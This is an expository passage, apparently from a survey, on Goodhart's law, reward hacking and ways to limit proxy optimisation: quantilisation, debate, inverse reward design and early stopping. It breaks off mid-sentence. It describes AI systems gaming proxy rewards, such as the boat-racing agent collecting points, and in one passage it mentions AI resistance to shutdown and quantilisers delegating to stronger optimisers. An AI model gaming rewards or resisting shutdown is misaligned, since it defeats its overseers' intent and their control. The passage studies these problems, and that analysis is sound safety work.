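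When the target has no formula, what one can still claim depends on whether there is a definite target that nobody has managed to write down or no definite target at all.

### A target that exists but is hidden

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann prove that people's preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, even if those preferences are definite. They describe a person by a reward $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$.

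Someone who smokes every evening may enjoy smoking and act sensibly on that preference, or he may want to stop but give in to a craving. He may even hate smoking and have a planner that reliably does the opposite of what he wants. All three explanations fit his behaviour. If he says he wants to stop, that statement is also behaviour to be explained. In general, for any reward, some planner ignores it and produces exactly the observed policy, so every reward is compatible with everything a person does.

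One might hope to rule out the strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Let $K(\pi)$ be the length of the shortest program for the policy itself. Running any planner on the reward it is paired with reproduces the policy, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be shorter than $K(\pi)$ by more than a fixed amount. But some absurd pairs come within a fixed amount of that minimum:

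- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises reward;
- a reward of zero for everything, with the whole policy built into the planner.

The person never makes a mistake under the first pair and always does under the second, so an assistant that served the first reward perfectly would be the worst possible assistant by the second. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a realistic account to be longer than these because it also has to describe where the person's wants end and the biases begin, though this is a plausible argument, not a theorem. They conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about how people fall short of rationality that observation alone can't supply.

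The Bradley–Terry model is one such assumption. If 70% of raters choose a flattering response over a blunt one, the fitted model scores the flattering response 0.85 higher. A mirror-image model, in which people are more likely to pick whichever response they value less, would score it 0.85 lower and fit the data just as well. Nobody believes the mirror-image model, but a milder ambiguity is realistic, since the raters may like flattery, or they may want accuracy and judge it badly when a response flatters them. More comparisons of the same kind can't separate these explanations. Asking raters again after they have checked the facts might help, but only if one assumes that considered choices are better evidence of what people want than quick ones.

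On this diagnosis, a policy's regret against people's true reward has a definite value, but nobody knows it. Researchers can still prove conditional claims, such as that a training method recovers what raters want if they choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Without that condition, the claim also depends on how raters actually choose, which is a question of psychology.

### No single target

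In the five-post series *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner rejects the idea that people have a definite hidden utility function. People are physical systems that only roughly resemble agents with goals, so anyone who infers their values must decide what counts as part of the person, which surroundings matter, what to do when the person says different things on different days, and how to extend the inferred values to situations the person has never faced. Different choices lead to different values, and Steiner sees no uniquely correct way to make them. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he accepts that someone who knew the exact state of his brain could still draw different conclusions about what he wants.

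Steiner uses the term *Absolute Goodhart* for the usual view that there is one set of true values, that a proxy doesn't fully match them, and that optimisation widens the gap. He replaces it with *Relative Goodhart*, in which there are no true values and we can only compare different sets of inferred values with each other.

The two pictures give the same answer in easy cases. An AI system trained on the score of a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonus points while its boat burned. Any sensible account of what the developers wanted includes finishing the race. The accounts differ in stranger cases, such as whether it would be good for a person to have their brain scanned and destroyed so that a computer could run a copy.

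Steiner has no true values to judge an AI system against, so he proposes that a system misbehaves if it models people in a way they would object to, settles conflicts between models in a way they dislike, or pushes the world into a state where describing people as having preferences no longer makes sense. The first two tests depend on people's preferences about how others should interpret them, which someone also has to infer. Steiner admits this circularity and thinks it acceptable. A reader objected that an AI system may sometimes have only unfamiliar options, because the future will differ from the past, especially if people want the system to invent new technology. The proposal gives little guidance for that situation.

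Relative Goodhart replaces an unmeasurable quantity with one that engineers can partly measure. They could fit several reward models, each with different assumptions about how raters make mistakes, and look for responses on which the models disagree. Wide disagreement would mean that the result depends heavily on the choice of assumptions. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all the models could share a mistake. Someone would also still have to decide which assumptions are reasonable enough to include.

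### Assuming a target for the sake of argument

One commenter replied that Steiner's list of choices shows only that a good model of someone's values is hard to find, not that none exists. The same commenter defended the usual picture, which assumes a definite target, as an impossibility result. Assuming the target makes the argument stronger, because if optimising a proxy goes wrong even with a definite target, the problem is at least as hard without one.

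The definition of success determines whether the difficulty remains. Suppose "a good summary of a medical report" has two acceptable readings, and three possible summaries score as follows.

| Summary | Score on reading 1 | Score on reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Breezy | 1 | 0 |
| Technical | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If a summary must score at least 0.5 on every acceptable reading, only the mixed summary succeeds, and each further reading can only make success harder. An impossibility result for any one reading then rules out success altogether, as the reply requires. But if a good score on any one reading is enough, all three summaries succeed. This standard is closer to Steiner's position that an AI system should aim for somewhere within a "fuzzy blob of values" instead of a single point. Under it, more acceptable readings make the problem easier, and an impossibility result for one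 reading does not rule out success on the others.

The reply also supports only negative claims. To show that a proxy can fail, one can assume a target, derive the failure, and add that real cases are no easier. But proving that a proxy's regret is at most 0.02 requires either the target itself or a set of possible targets for which the bound holds, along with evidence that the set includes the intended target.

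### How much of a target a claim needs

There are intermediate cases between having a complete formula for the target and having no target at all. In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines what one must assume about value to show that maximising a proxy does harm. Some of these assumptions are modest enough that people who doubt a true utility function exists could accept them.

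The information in a utility function depends on which changes to its numbers preserve its meaning. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, preserves the temperatures described by multiplying each reading by a positive number and adding a constant, which is called a *positive affine transformation*. If only changes of this kind preserve the meaning of utilities, we can say that one loss is twice as large as another. But if only the order of the utilities has meaning, we can stretch the scale unevenly, so the relative sizes of losses are meaningless.

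Neth uses a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). A state of the world is a list of features, such as how much happiness or beauty it contains. Each feature has a lower bound. Each state also has a cost, and a limit on that cost stops all the features from being high at once. True utility depends on every feature, while the proxy depends on only some. The proxy, the true utility and the cost are all continuous and increase with each feature they depend on.

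Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if maximising the proxy leads to some final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state. If an omitted feature were above its bound, reducing it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts would then raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the maximum. The proof doesn't use true utility, so it holds whatever people value, but showing that the final state is bad requires a further premise.

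In Neth's example, $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty. True utility is $x + y$, both features must be at least 0, and the cost limit is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The world starts at $(3, 3)$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. The table shows one possible path. Spare resources go to happiness first, and then further gains in happiness reduce beauty.

| $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
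| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility first rises and then falls well below its starting value. The highest achievable true utility is 6.64, with $x$ and $y$ both at about 3.32.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls *Compactness* to explain when this happens. It requires that, for any utility level, the states that meet the cost limit and reach that level form a compact set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must break the cost limit or bring utility below that level. They prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for every proxy and utility level, maximising the proxy ends at or below that level if some omitted feature can fall low enough. In the example, if beauty could fall to −5 instead of 0, maximising happiness would end with a true utility of about −0.7.

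Neth raises two objections. First, the harm depends on the lower bounds being low, and they may not be. If the world starts at $(2, 2)$, Compactness still holds, but maximising happiness raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Second, Compactness rules out any utility function with a floor. Replacing $x + y$ with $1/(1 + e^{-(x+y)})$ keeps every state in the same order, and maximising happiness from $(3, 3)$ still ends in a worse state, but the new utility never falls below zero. If the required level is below zero, every state meets it, and Compactness fails because one can keep reducing both features forever without breaking the cost limit.

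Compactness therefore needs more than an ordering of states. Neth proves that it survives positive affine transformations, the usual standard for utility in decision theory. It also survives any other order-preserving change that leaves utility unbounded below, such as cubing it. But the conclusion that compactness is meant to support, "arbitrarily large losses", is meaningful only if the sizes of losses are meaningful.

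Neth proposes two less demanding conditions. One, *Actual Balance*, holds if some omitted feature starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy drives omitted features to their lower bounds, so if the condition holds, the final state must be worse than the start. The condition holds from $(3, 3)$, because no feasible state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but it fails from $(2, 2)$.

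Actual Balance still holds after any change that preserves the order of states, and Neth notes that the order need not be complete. The condition only compares other states with the starting one, so those other states don't have to be ranked against each other. People who disagree about how to rank two possible futures may still agree that both are worse than the present.

*Minimal Balance* requires only that every best feasible state has some omitted feature above its lower bound, so maximising the proxy does not reach a best state. The condition doesn't depend on how the other states compare, so it still holds after any change to the ranking that leaves the same states best. It holds from both starting points, including $(2, 2)$, where maximising the proxy is an improvement.

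Neither condition measures how much utility is lost. To measure that, Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the highest achievable utility minus the utility at the proxy's maximum, which is the same as regret. *Actual proxy loss* is the utility at the start minus the utility at the proxy's maximum. Starting from $(3, 3)$, the ideal loss is 2.40 and the actual loss is 1.75. Only the ratio of actual to ideal loss, 0.73, is independent of the units of utility, and even this ratio is meaningful only if utilities are defined up to a positive affine transformation.

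Taking averages requires the same structure. In the medicine example, a proxy ranked every response correctly but still ranked two policies in the wrong order. Most of the bounds in the earlier sections concern average rewards, so applying them requires more than agreement about which responses are better.

All of Neth's results describe the endpoint of unconstrained optimisation. They give no rate, and a policy held close to its reference may never get near that endpoint. A reward model also differs from the proxy in the example because it scores whole responses. It omits whatever the text doesn't reveal, such as whether the user will be better informed next month. Following Neth's advice to stop optimising when things get worse requires knowing only whether they are getting better or worse, though that can be hard to find out.

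### Counting clear violations

People who disagree about which states are best may still agree that some outputs are unacceptable. For example, a chat model that calls a lethal drug combination safe has failed under any interpretation of helpfulness. A target must at least rule out some outputs for us to measure anything against it.

| What people agree on | A claim this can support |
|---|---|
| Utilities, up to a positive affine transformation | Maximising the proxy loses 73% as much against the start as against the best state |
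| An ordering of states | Maximising the proxy ends in a worse state than the start |
| Which states are best | Maximising the proxy does not reach a best state |
| Which outputs are clear violations | Three of 1,000 sampled responses were violations |

If judges can decide each case, "violation" is a written target, with a loss of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. An engineer can train a classifier to detect violations, and the consistency theorems for classification apply to it. The engineer can also use sampling to bound the violation rate. If 1,000 random responses contain no violations, the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3% for responses drawn in the same way. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 2,000 responses would often pass this test, and further optimisation could change the rate.

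A model that refuses every request may have no violations and be useless, so the number of violations doesn't measure quality. A lower count doesn't necessarily mean a safer model either, because one dangerous answer about medicines may do more harm than ten insults. Comparing harms this way requires ranking the violations, and people have to agree on more to rank them than to list them.

The list will also be incomplete. Smith imagines a contract for manufacturing a refrigerator. It would specify temperature, power and price, but it probably wouldn't say that the refrigerator mustn't throw projectiles at whoever opens the door. A count of listed violations can therefore miss failures that nobody thought to list but everyone would immediately recognise as clear failures.

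### A claim that reward hacking is inevitable

A proof may use more of the target than its stated assumptions suggest. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, derive reward hacking from five axioms. They chose the axioms so that no alignment researcher should find any of them deniable:

- The quality of an output has several dimensions.
- Evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are.
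- The agent responds to evaluation.
- The agent's resources are finite.
- Each pair of tools that an agent can combine may add new dimensions of quality.

According to the abstract, any optimised agent will then put too little effort into the dimensions that evaluation doesn't cover. But "too little" requires a right amount, and none of the axioms provides one. The right amount comes from the next part of the paper, where Wang and Huang give the designers a true objective,

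$$W(q) = \sum_i w_i\, q_i$$

in which $q_i$ is the quality of the output in dimension $i$ and every weight $w_i$ is positive. They allow other increasing, strictly concave functions in place of the weighted sum, but each of these is also a definite function of quality. The proof further assumes diminishing returns to effort and an agent whose own objective blends the evaluation with $W$ in fixed proportions. The paper therefore assumes the kind of target whose existence Steiner denies, without listing it among the axioms.

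Suppose quality consists of tone, which the reward model scores, and accuracy, which it misses. The designers' objective $W$ gives each a weight of 1, while the evaluation gives tone a weight of 1 and accuracy none. The agent divides one unit of effort between them, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the agent's objective is half evaluation and half $W$, its weights are 1 for tone and 0.5 for accuracy, so it spends 80% of its effort on tone. An even split would maximize $W$, and the agent's split scores 5% lower.

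An observer who saw only the 80–20 split could not tell that anything was wrong, because the same split would be ideal if the designers cared twice as much about tone as about accuracy. Wang and Huang propose estimating the designers' weights by asking experts or studying users, but these estimates are also proxies for the intention.

The conclusions also differ in how much of the target must be specified. Showing that the agent misses the best allocation requires only that there be a best allocation, as with Minimal Balance. Wang and Huang's *distortion index*, which they present as a way to predict reward hacking before deployment, requires numerical weights because it divides the agent's weight on each dimension by the designers' weight.

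One of their predictions from this index is false. They state that when returns to effort are the same in every dimension, an agent overinvests in any evaluated dimension whose index is above 1. A counterexample adds a third dimension, length, to the example, again with a true weight of 1. If the reward model gives tone a weight of 1.2 and length a weight of 5, the indices are 1.1 for tone, 3 for length and 0.5 for accuracy. The agent then spends about 12% of its effort on tone, when the best share is a third. Tone gets too little effort despite its index above 1 because so much goes to length.

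If each tool added to an agent can interact with every existing one, the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Evaluation budgets usually grow more slowly, so the share of dimensions that evaluation covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang infer that hacking becomes more severe without bound. But the dimensions left out may account for little of the value, and Wang and Huang acknowledge that the number of dimensions depends on how the analyst divides up quality. If the true weights always add up to 1 and the agent's effort is fixed, the loss cannot exceed the quality that all of that effort would produce in a single dimension.

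The argument about assuming a target for the sake of an impossibility result also applies here. In this model, any split that puts some effort into every dimension is the best one for exactly one set of relative weights. If the designers would accept several sets of weights, no split is best for all of them, though it may be best for one.

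## Choosing a definition or a limit on optimisation when no proof is available

A designer whose target is only an intention can replace it with something defined, such as a probability distribution over rewards or the verdict of an idealised judge, and then prove or measure how well a model does by that definition. The definition may be wrong, however. Alternatively, the designer can leave the intention undefined and limit the optimisation, so that a guarantee holds for every target in some large class, but this also limits the benefits of optimisation.

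### A distribution over possible rewards

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what she wants. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She has only lawns and dirt paths in mind. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. Her reward gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive into it.

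The inference assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they were thinking of. Let $\tilde\phi$ describe the robot's average path through that environment when it optimises Alice's reward, for example as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. If $w$ lists how much she really values each terrain, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(w \mid \text{Alice's reward}) \propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{\,b\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}$$

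where $P(w)$ is the prior, $b$ measures her skill at writing rewards, and $Z(w)$ adds up the exponential term over every reward she might have written.

Suppose she can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along dirt and one that sends it across grass, and one route is truly better by 2. With $b = 1$, she writes the right reward with probability $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or 88%. A robot that starts out undecided and receives the dirt reward should therefore be 88% confident that dirt is better.

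The weight on lava, by contrast, is always multiplied by zero and cancels out of the fraction, because no path in Alice's environment crosses lava. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the robot remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, whatever weight Alice's reward gave it.

This uncertainty matters only if the robot plans with it. Maximising the expected reward is the same as using the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible weights and choose the path that earns the most reward under the least favourable ones. One sampled set of weights with a large penalty for lava is then enough to keep the robot away from it.

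They tested this in a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector. It received only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that optimised the written reward literally. Both kinds did worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could misclassify lava as a target.

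The method gives the right probabilities if the prior and the model of the designer are right, but the paper proves no limit on regret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unlikely to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the prior gives a 1% probability that lava is harmful, a sample of a hundred rewards will miss that possibility 37% of the time. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes the same assumption about designers and otherwise requires only that Bayesian inference over the possible rewards be computationally feasible, so someone still has to choose the prior.

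The model of the designer connects what Alice wants to what she does, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The model allows for random mistakes, but many participants in the Hungry Thirsty study made the same mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors like this to later work.

Planning for the worst case has its own problems. The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even something good like a pot of gold, so the researchers suggest having it ask the designer further questions. Its choices can also depend on where zero is set on each reward's scale. Suppose option A scores 5 under one sampled reward and 0 under another, while option B scores 1 under both. The robot chooses B because B's lowest score is higher. Subtracting 4 from every score under the first reward doesn't change the ranking of the options under that reward,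 but A now scores 1 and 0 and B scores −3 and 1, so the robot chooses A. In the experiments, setting zero at the robot's average behaviour in training worked best, though the researchers expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

### Idealised human judgement

The target can also be defined as the answer people would reach if they could check every step of an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves theorems about a target like this. It considers yes-or-no questions whose answers have a proof made of steps small enough for a person to judge, even if the whole proof is far too long to read. The paper models human judgement as an *oracle*, a function that answers any small question. The oracle and the rules for combining its answers determine the right answer to the large question.

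In a debate, two AI systems argue about a question, and a person judges only a small part of the argument. If the question is about a large change to a program, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one function, and then to which version of a library the company uses, which anyone can look up.

Earlier versions of debate are vulnerable to *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both sides can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. The honest opponent therefore knows that one of the claims is false but can't tell which.

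In the new protocol, the opponent only has to estimate probabilities. This *estimator* could assign each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The *prover*, which made the claims, picks one and scores points if it correctly predicts whether the estimate is too high or too low. Since the prover can't locate the false claim either, it will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. The debate then continues on that claim, with larger rewards in each round, until a person judges the last small question.

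An honest prover must know the answers to all the claims its argument uses, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that if each claim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$ of changing, for some modest number $\rho$. A proof that depends on all 100 of its steps has $\rho = 100$. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority verdict has $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are, because overturning it would take errors in a quarter of the favourable ones.

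If the argument has $d$ levels and both conditions hold, an honest prover's expected score is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on almost every question. A prover that is right on a share $p$ of questions averages at most $p/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$ against a suitable estimator, where $\eta$ is an error that the estimator can reduce with more computation. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, an honest prover's expected score is at least 0.0039, and a prover that is right on 60% of questions averages at most 0.0023 plus $\eta$.

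From this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive a guarantee about training. Suppose each condition fails on at most a fraction $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. If training reaches an approximate equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds, the prover is right on more than a fraction $1 - 5\epsilon$ of questions. In the example, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires each condition to fail on at most one question in 25,600.

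The proof establishes that a suitable estimator exists, but its construction uses the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims at each level. This factor is about 1,500 for three claims and 10 billion for ten. Combining many independent pieces of evidence makes an argument more stable, but the bound is small enough to be practical only for a few claims at a time. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the 2025 preprint's main theorem that came from the definition of stability.

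Some correct arguments lose under this protocol because every version the prover can find is unstable. The researchers accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. For mathematical claims, they suggest machine-checked proofs.

The theorems hold for any oracle, including one that gives the flattering answer to every small question, in which case the flattering answer would count as correct overall. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems still to solve. To apply the result to a question such as "Is this response helpful?", someone would also have to divide that question into smaller ones and write a rule for combining the answers. That rule would amount to a definition of helpfulness, which the designers didn't have.

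### A written specification of behaviour

A company can also write a document describing in ordinary language how its model should behave, and ask raters whether each response complies. The raters' verdicts are then the target. Raters have little room to disagree about whether a response follows an instruction to answer in the user's language, but a lot of room to disagree about whether it follows one to be frank but kind. The document defines a single target only to the extent that people who apply it independently reach the same verdicts.

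Raw agreement can exaggerate how consistently raters judge responses. If two raters each mark a random 90% of responses as compliant, without reading any of them, they will agree on about 82%, so agreement of 85% would be only slightly better than chance.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro offers some evidence about a narrower kind of specification. Two reviews of the same 286 flagged tasks found 249 and 200 broken, so their verdicts differed on at least 49 tasks, or 17%. Reviewers would probably agree more often on a random sample than on tasks that a filter had flagged. But they should also find it easier to settle whether a test matches a description than whether a response is kind.

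Disagreement between raters also limits any automatic grader trained to replace them. Where two reviews differ, the grader's single verdict must disagree with at least one of them. Across these 286 tasks, its average rate of disagreement with the two reviews must therefore be at least 8.6%, however much data it is trained on.

If raters agree, compliance is a written target, just as a clear violation is. But raters can agree perfectly about a document that omits something important, as Smith's specification for the factoring program did.

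### Limiting how much likelier an output can become

*Quantilisation* limits optimisation without requiring a definition of the intention. A $q$-quantiliser ranks the reference policy's possible outputs by proxy score and returns a random one from the top fraction $q$. Jessica Taylor proposed the method while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results.

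Let $c(y)$ be the cost of output $y$, which can be anything the designers would regret, as long as it is never negative. The quantiliser gives each output in the top fraction a probability of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/q$ and every other output a probability of zero. (If an output straddles the cut-off, its probability rises by less.) The expected cost is therefore

$$\sum_{y \text{ in top } q} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{q}\, c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_{\text{all } y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, c(y)$$

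because adding the costs of the remaining outputs can't reduce the sum. The right-hand side is the reference policy's expected cost divided by $q$. If $q = 0.1$ and the reference policy's expected cost is 0.001, the quantiliser's is at most 0.01. The designers don't have to know what $c$ is, so the guarantee covers every non-negative cost at once.

Best-of-n sampling has the same guarantee with $n$ in place of $1/q$, because the chance that a response is among the $n$ draws is at most $n\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. A KL penalty doesn't cap the ratio, so it can fail when scores have heavy tails. A chi-squared penalty limits only the average ratio.

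For a given cap, the quantiliser raises the average proxy score more. When no output may become more than $1/q$ times as likely, the average score is highest if the highest-scoring outputs get as much probability as the cap allows until the total reaches 1, which is how a quantiliser assigns probability. The table compares the two methods in the medicine example, where the reward model gives its highest score to a dangerous response with a reference probability of 0.05%. The middle columns give the average rank of the chosen output among the reference policy's outputs, in the general case without ties.

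| Cap on likelihood ratio | Average percentile, quantiliser | Average percentile, best-of-n | Dangerous, quantiliser | Dangerous, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.0 | 90.9 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.95 | 99.9 | 50% | 39% |

The quantiliser reaches its limit exactly, because here the costly output is also the one with the top score.

The guarantee only limits average harm to a multiple of the reference policy's average, so it is weak if that average is high or unknown. If the reference policy gives harmful responses 20% of the time, a limit of ten times that rate is 200%, which rules nothing out. A rare catastrophe can also dominate the average. If one output in 100,000 does a million times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, it adds the harm of 10 ordinary mistakes to the reference policy's average, and a 0.1-quantiliser could raise this to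 100.

Designers also have to show that the reference cost is low. To keep harmful responses below 0.1% with $q = 0.1$, the reference rate must be below 0.01%, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 sampled responses with no harmful ones. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect a low cost when the reference policy imitates a human teacher. The teacher may forget to include some failures in the reward, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. This argument is less convincing for a language model, whose reference policy may have faults that its designers have never seen.

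*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted reference distribution would come from, and warns that lowering $q$ raises the risk but will seem to improve performance until a failure, which may be sudden. In the medicine example, $q = 0.9$ already removes nearly all the vague responses. Lowering $q$ further barely changes the average proxy score, but the share of dangerous responses rises from 0.06% at $q = 0.9$ to 50% at $q = 0.001$.

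Quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI. One reason is that the limit on how much more likely each action can become multiplies across decisions. With $q = 0.1$, ten decisions can make a sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the reference policy. For example, a harmful plan might need ten steps, each of which the reference policy takes 10% of the time and the proxy scores highest. The reference policy would complete the plan once in ten billion attempts on average, while the quantiliser would complete it every time. Choosing once among complete plans restores the cap of 10, but requires the system to generate and rank whole plans.

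An agent with modest aims might still build a stronger optimiser to achieve them. MIRI argues that a quantiliser will avoid this if its reference distribution makes such delegation very unlikely. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its own algorithm when it improves itself or builds other agents. Both points can hold, because the risk of delegation depends on the reference distribution. If that distribution imitates software engineers, who train optimisers as part of their job, delegation is not unlikely.

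A cap can also help with choosing responses to label when the designers can list the plausible rewards. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that their envelope sampling minimises the largest factor by which any policy trained on one of those rewards could make a response likelier than it was under the sampling distribution. If $\pi_f$ is the policy trained on reward $f$, the smallest achievable factor is

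$$Z = \sum_y \max_f \pi_f(y)$$

$Z$ is roughly the number of different policies that the designers' uncertainty allows. It equals 1 when all the plausible rewards lead to the same policy, and 2 when two of them lead to policies with no responses in common. In the second case, the best plan is to draw half the labels from each policy. The guarantee doesn't cover rewards missing from the list.

### Stopping at a calculated point

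Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. A policy's return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the rewards as weights. Each reward therefore points in some direction in the space of frequencies, and the angle $\theta$ between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree about policies. (The angle ignores differences between rewards that can't affect how policies compare.)

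The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Steepest-ascent training starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if $\theta$ is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face. The proxy keeps rising, but the true reward may start to fall, as Goodhart's law suggests.

Suppose the training path currently makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy reward, and the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. If both rewards have unit length, the proxy gains $\cos\varphi$ per unit of distance, while the true reward changes by $\cos(\varphi + \theta)$ in the worst case. That worst-case change is negative when the two angles add up to more than 90°, or equivalently when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Training should therefore stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below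 $\sin\theta$.

Take a face at 45° to the proxy's direction, along which the proxy gains 0.71 per unit. If the true reward is within 30° of the proxy, the threshold is 0.5 and training can continue, since even the worst true reward still rises by 0.26 per unit. If the angle could be 60°, the threshold is 0.87 and training should stop, because the true reward could now fall by 0.26 per unit. On a steepest path, the proxy's rate of gain never increases from one turn to the next, so waiting for a better face won't help. Among the policies on the path, the one at the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward. (Anyone implementing the rule should follow the paper's corollary, because its pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.)

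Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. They made proxies of varying closeness to each true reward by mixing it with an unrelated one in different proportions. Over 30,400 data points, the true reward fell below an earlier peak 19.3% of the time without the rule and never with it. Stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, and less when the angle was small.

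The guarantee covers every true reward within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. The researchers constructed both rewards, so they could calculate the angle. Engineers would have to estimate it, for example from expert judgments, and an intention with no formula has no direction, so its angle to the proxy can't be measured. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, training may end as badly as it would without the rule. Overestimating the angle only makes training stop sooner than necessary. In large environments, measuring how often a policy takes each action also takes a lot of resources and gives imprecise results.

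### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a rule called "chill optimization", in which designers build the best proxy available, optimise it until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. The rule requires only a judgment of whether the current state is better or worse than the one before, not an angle, a reference cost or a numerical utility.

In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, which starts at $(3, 3)$, the rule would stop near a true utility of 6.58 instead of continuing to 4.25. The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, because utility might fall from the first step. It also doesn't guarantee reaching the best state, which has a utility of 6.64 in this example.

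The rule is also hard to follow when the proxy's effects are slow to appear, because training will have gone too far by the time anyone notices. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while the proxy is still doing good. The rule assumes that people can stop the optimisation, but institutions may have legal reasons to continue, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth cites some evidence of such resistance in current language models, though it is unclear how much of it is role-play. Even so, Neth thinks this problem is more tractable than building an ideal proxy.

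Telling whether training has made a model better or worse also takes data. If raters compare responses from before and after a round of training, a 48% win rate for the new responses would suggest a slight decline, but measuring a win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons. The comparisons are also only a proxy for the intended goal.

Stopping at the first decline works best if the true reward has a single peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways that true reward can change as methods such as best-of-n optimise harder: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. Neth's rule works well in the first three cases, but in the fourth it stops before the true reward would have started to rise.

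### The gains these limits give up

A cap on likelihood limits benefits as much as harms, because the same derivation applies to any non-negative quantity. If the reference policy proposes a cure for a disease once in a million attempts, no method with a cap of 10 will propose it more than once in 100,000. This is a serious objection, because people often want an AI system to find answers that are otherwise very rare. Early stopping has a similar drawback. In about four-fifths of the cases that Karwowski and colleagues examined, the true reward never fell, so stopping early could only reduce it or leave it unchanged.

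Much of the reward that a limit on optimisation gives up may be proxy reward with no true value. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, and considers a quantiliser that picks a random state with a high observed reward and stays there. Suppose 1,000 states have an observed reward of at least 0.8, and this is correct in all but at most 50 of them, where the true reward is 0. The quantiliser's average true reward is then at least 0.76, while an agent that picks the state with the highest observed reward may choose one of the 50 and get nothing. The paper concludes that a quantiliser may give up a lot of observed reward and still often get more true reward. But its bounds depend heavily on assumptions, such as how common high-reward states are and whether the agent can stay in one.

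*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) puts a bound on the loss for a method that penalises drift from a reference distribution limited to responses that a learned safety check accepts. Compared with any policy that uses only those responses, the method's true reward is lower by at most

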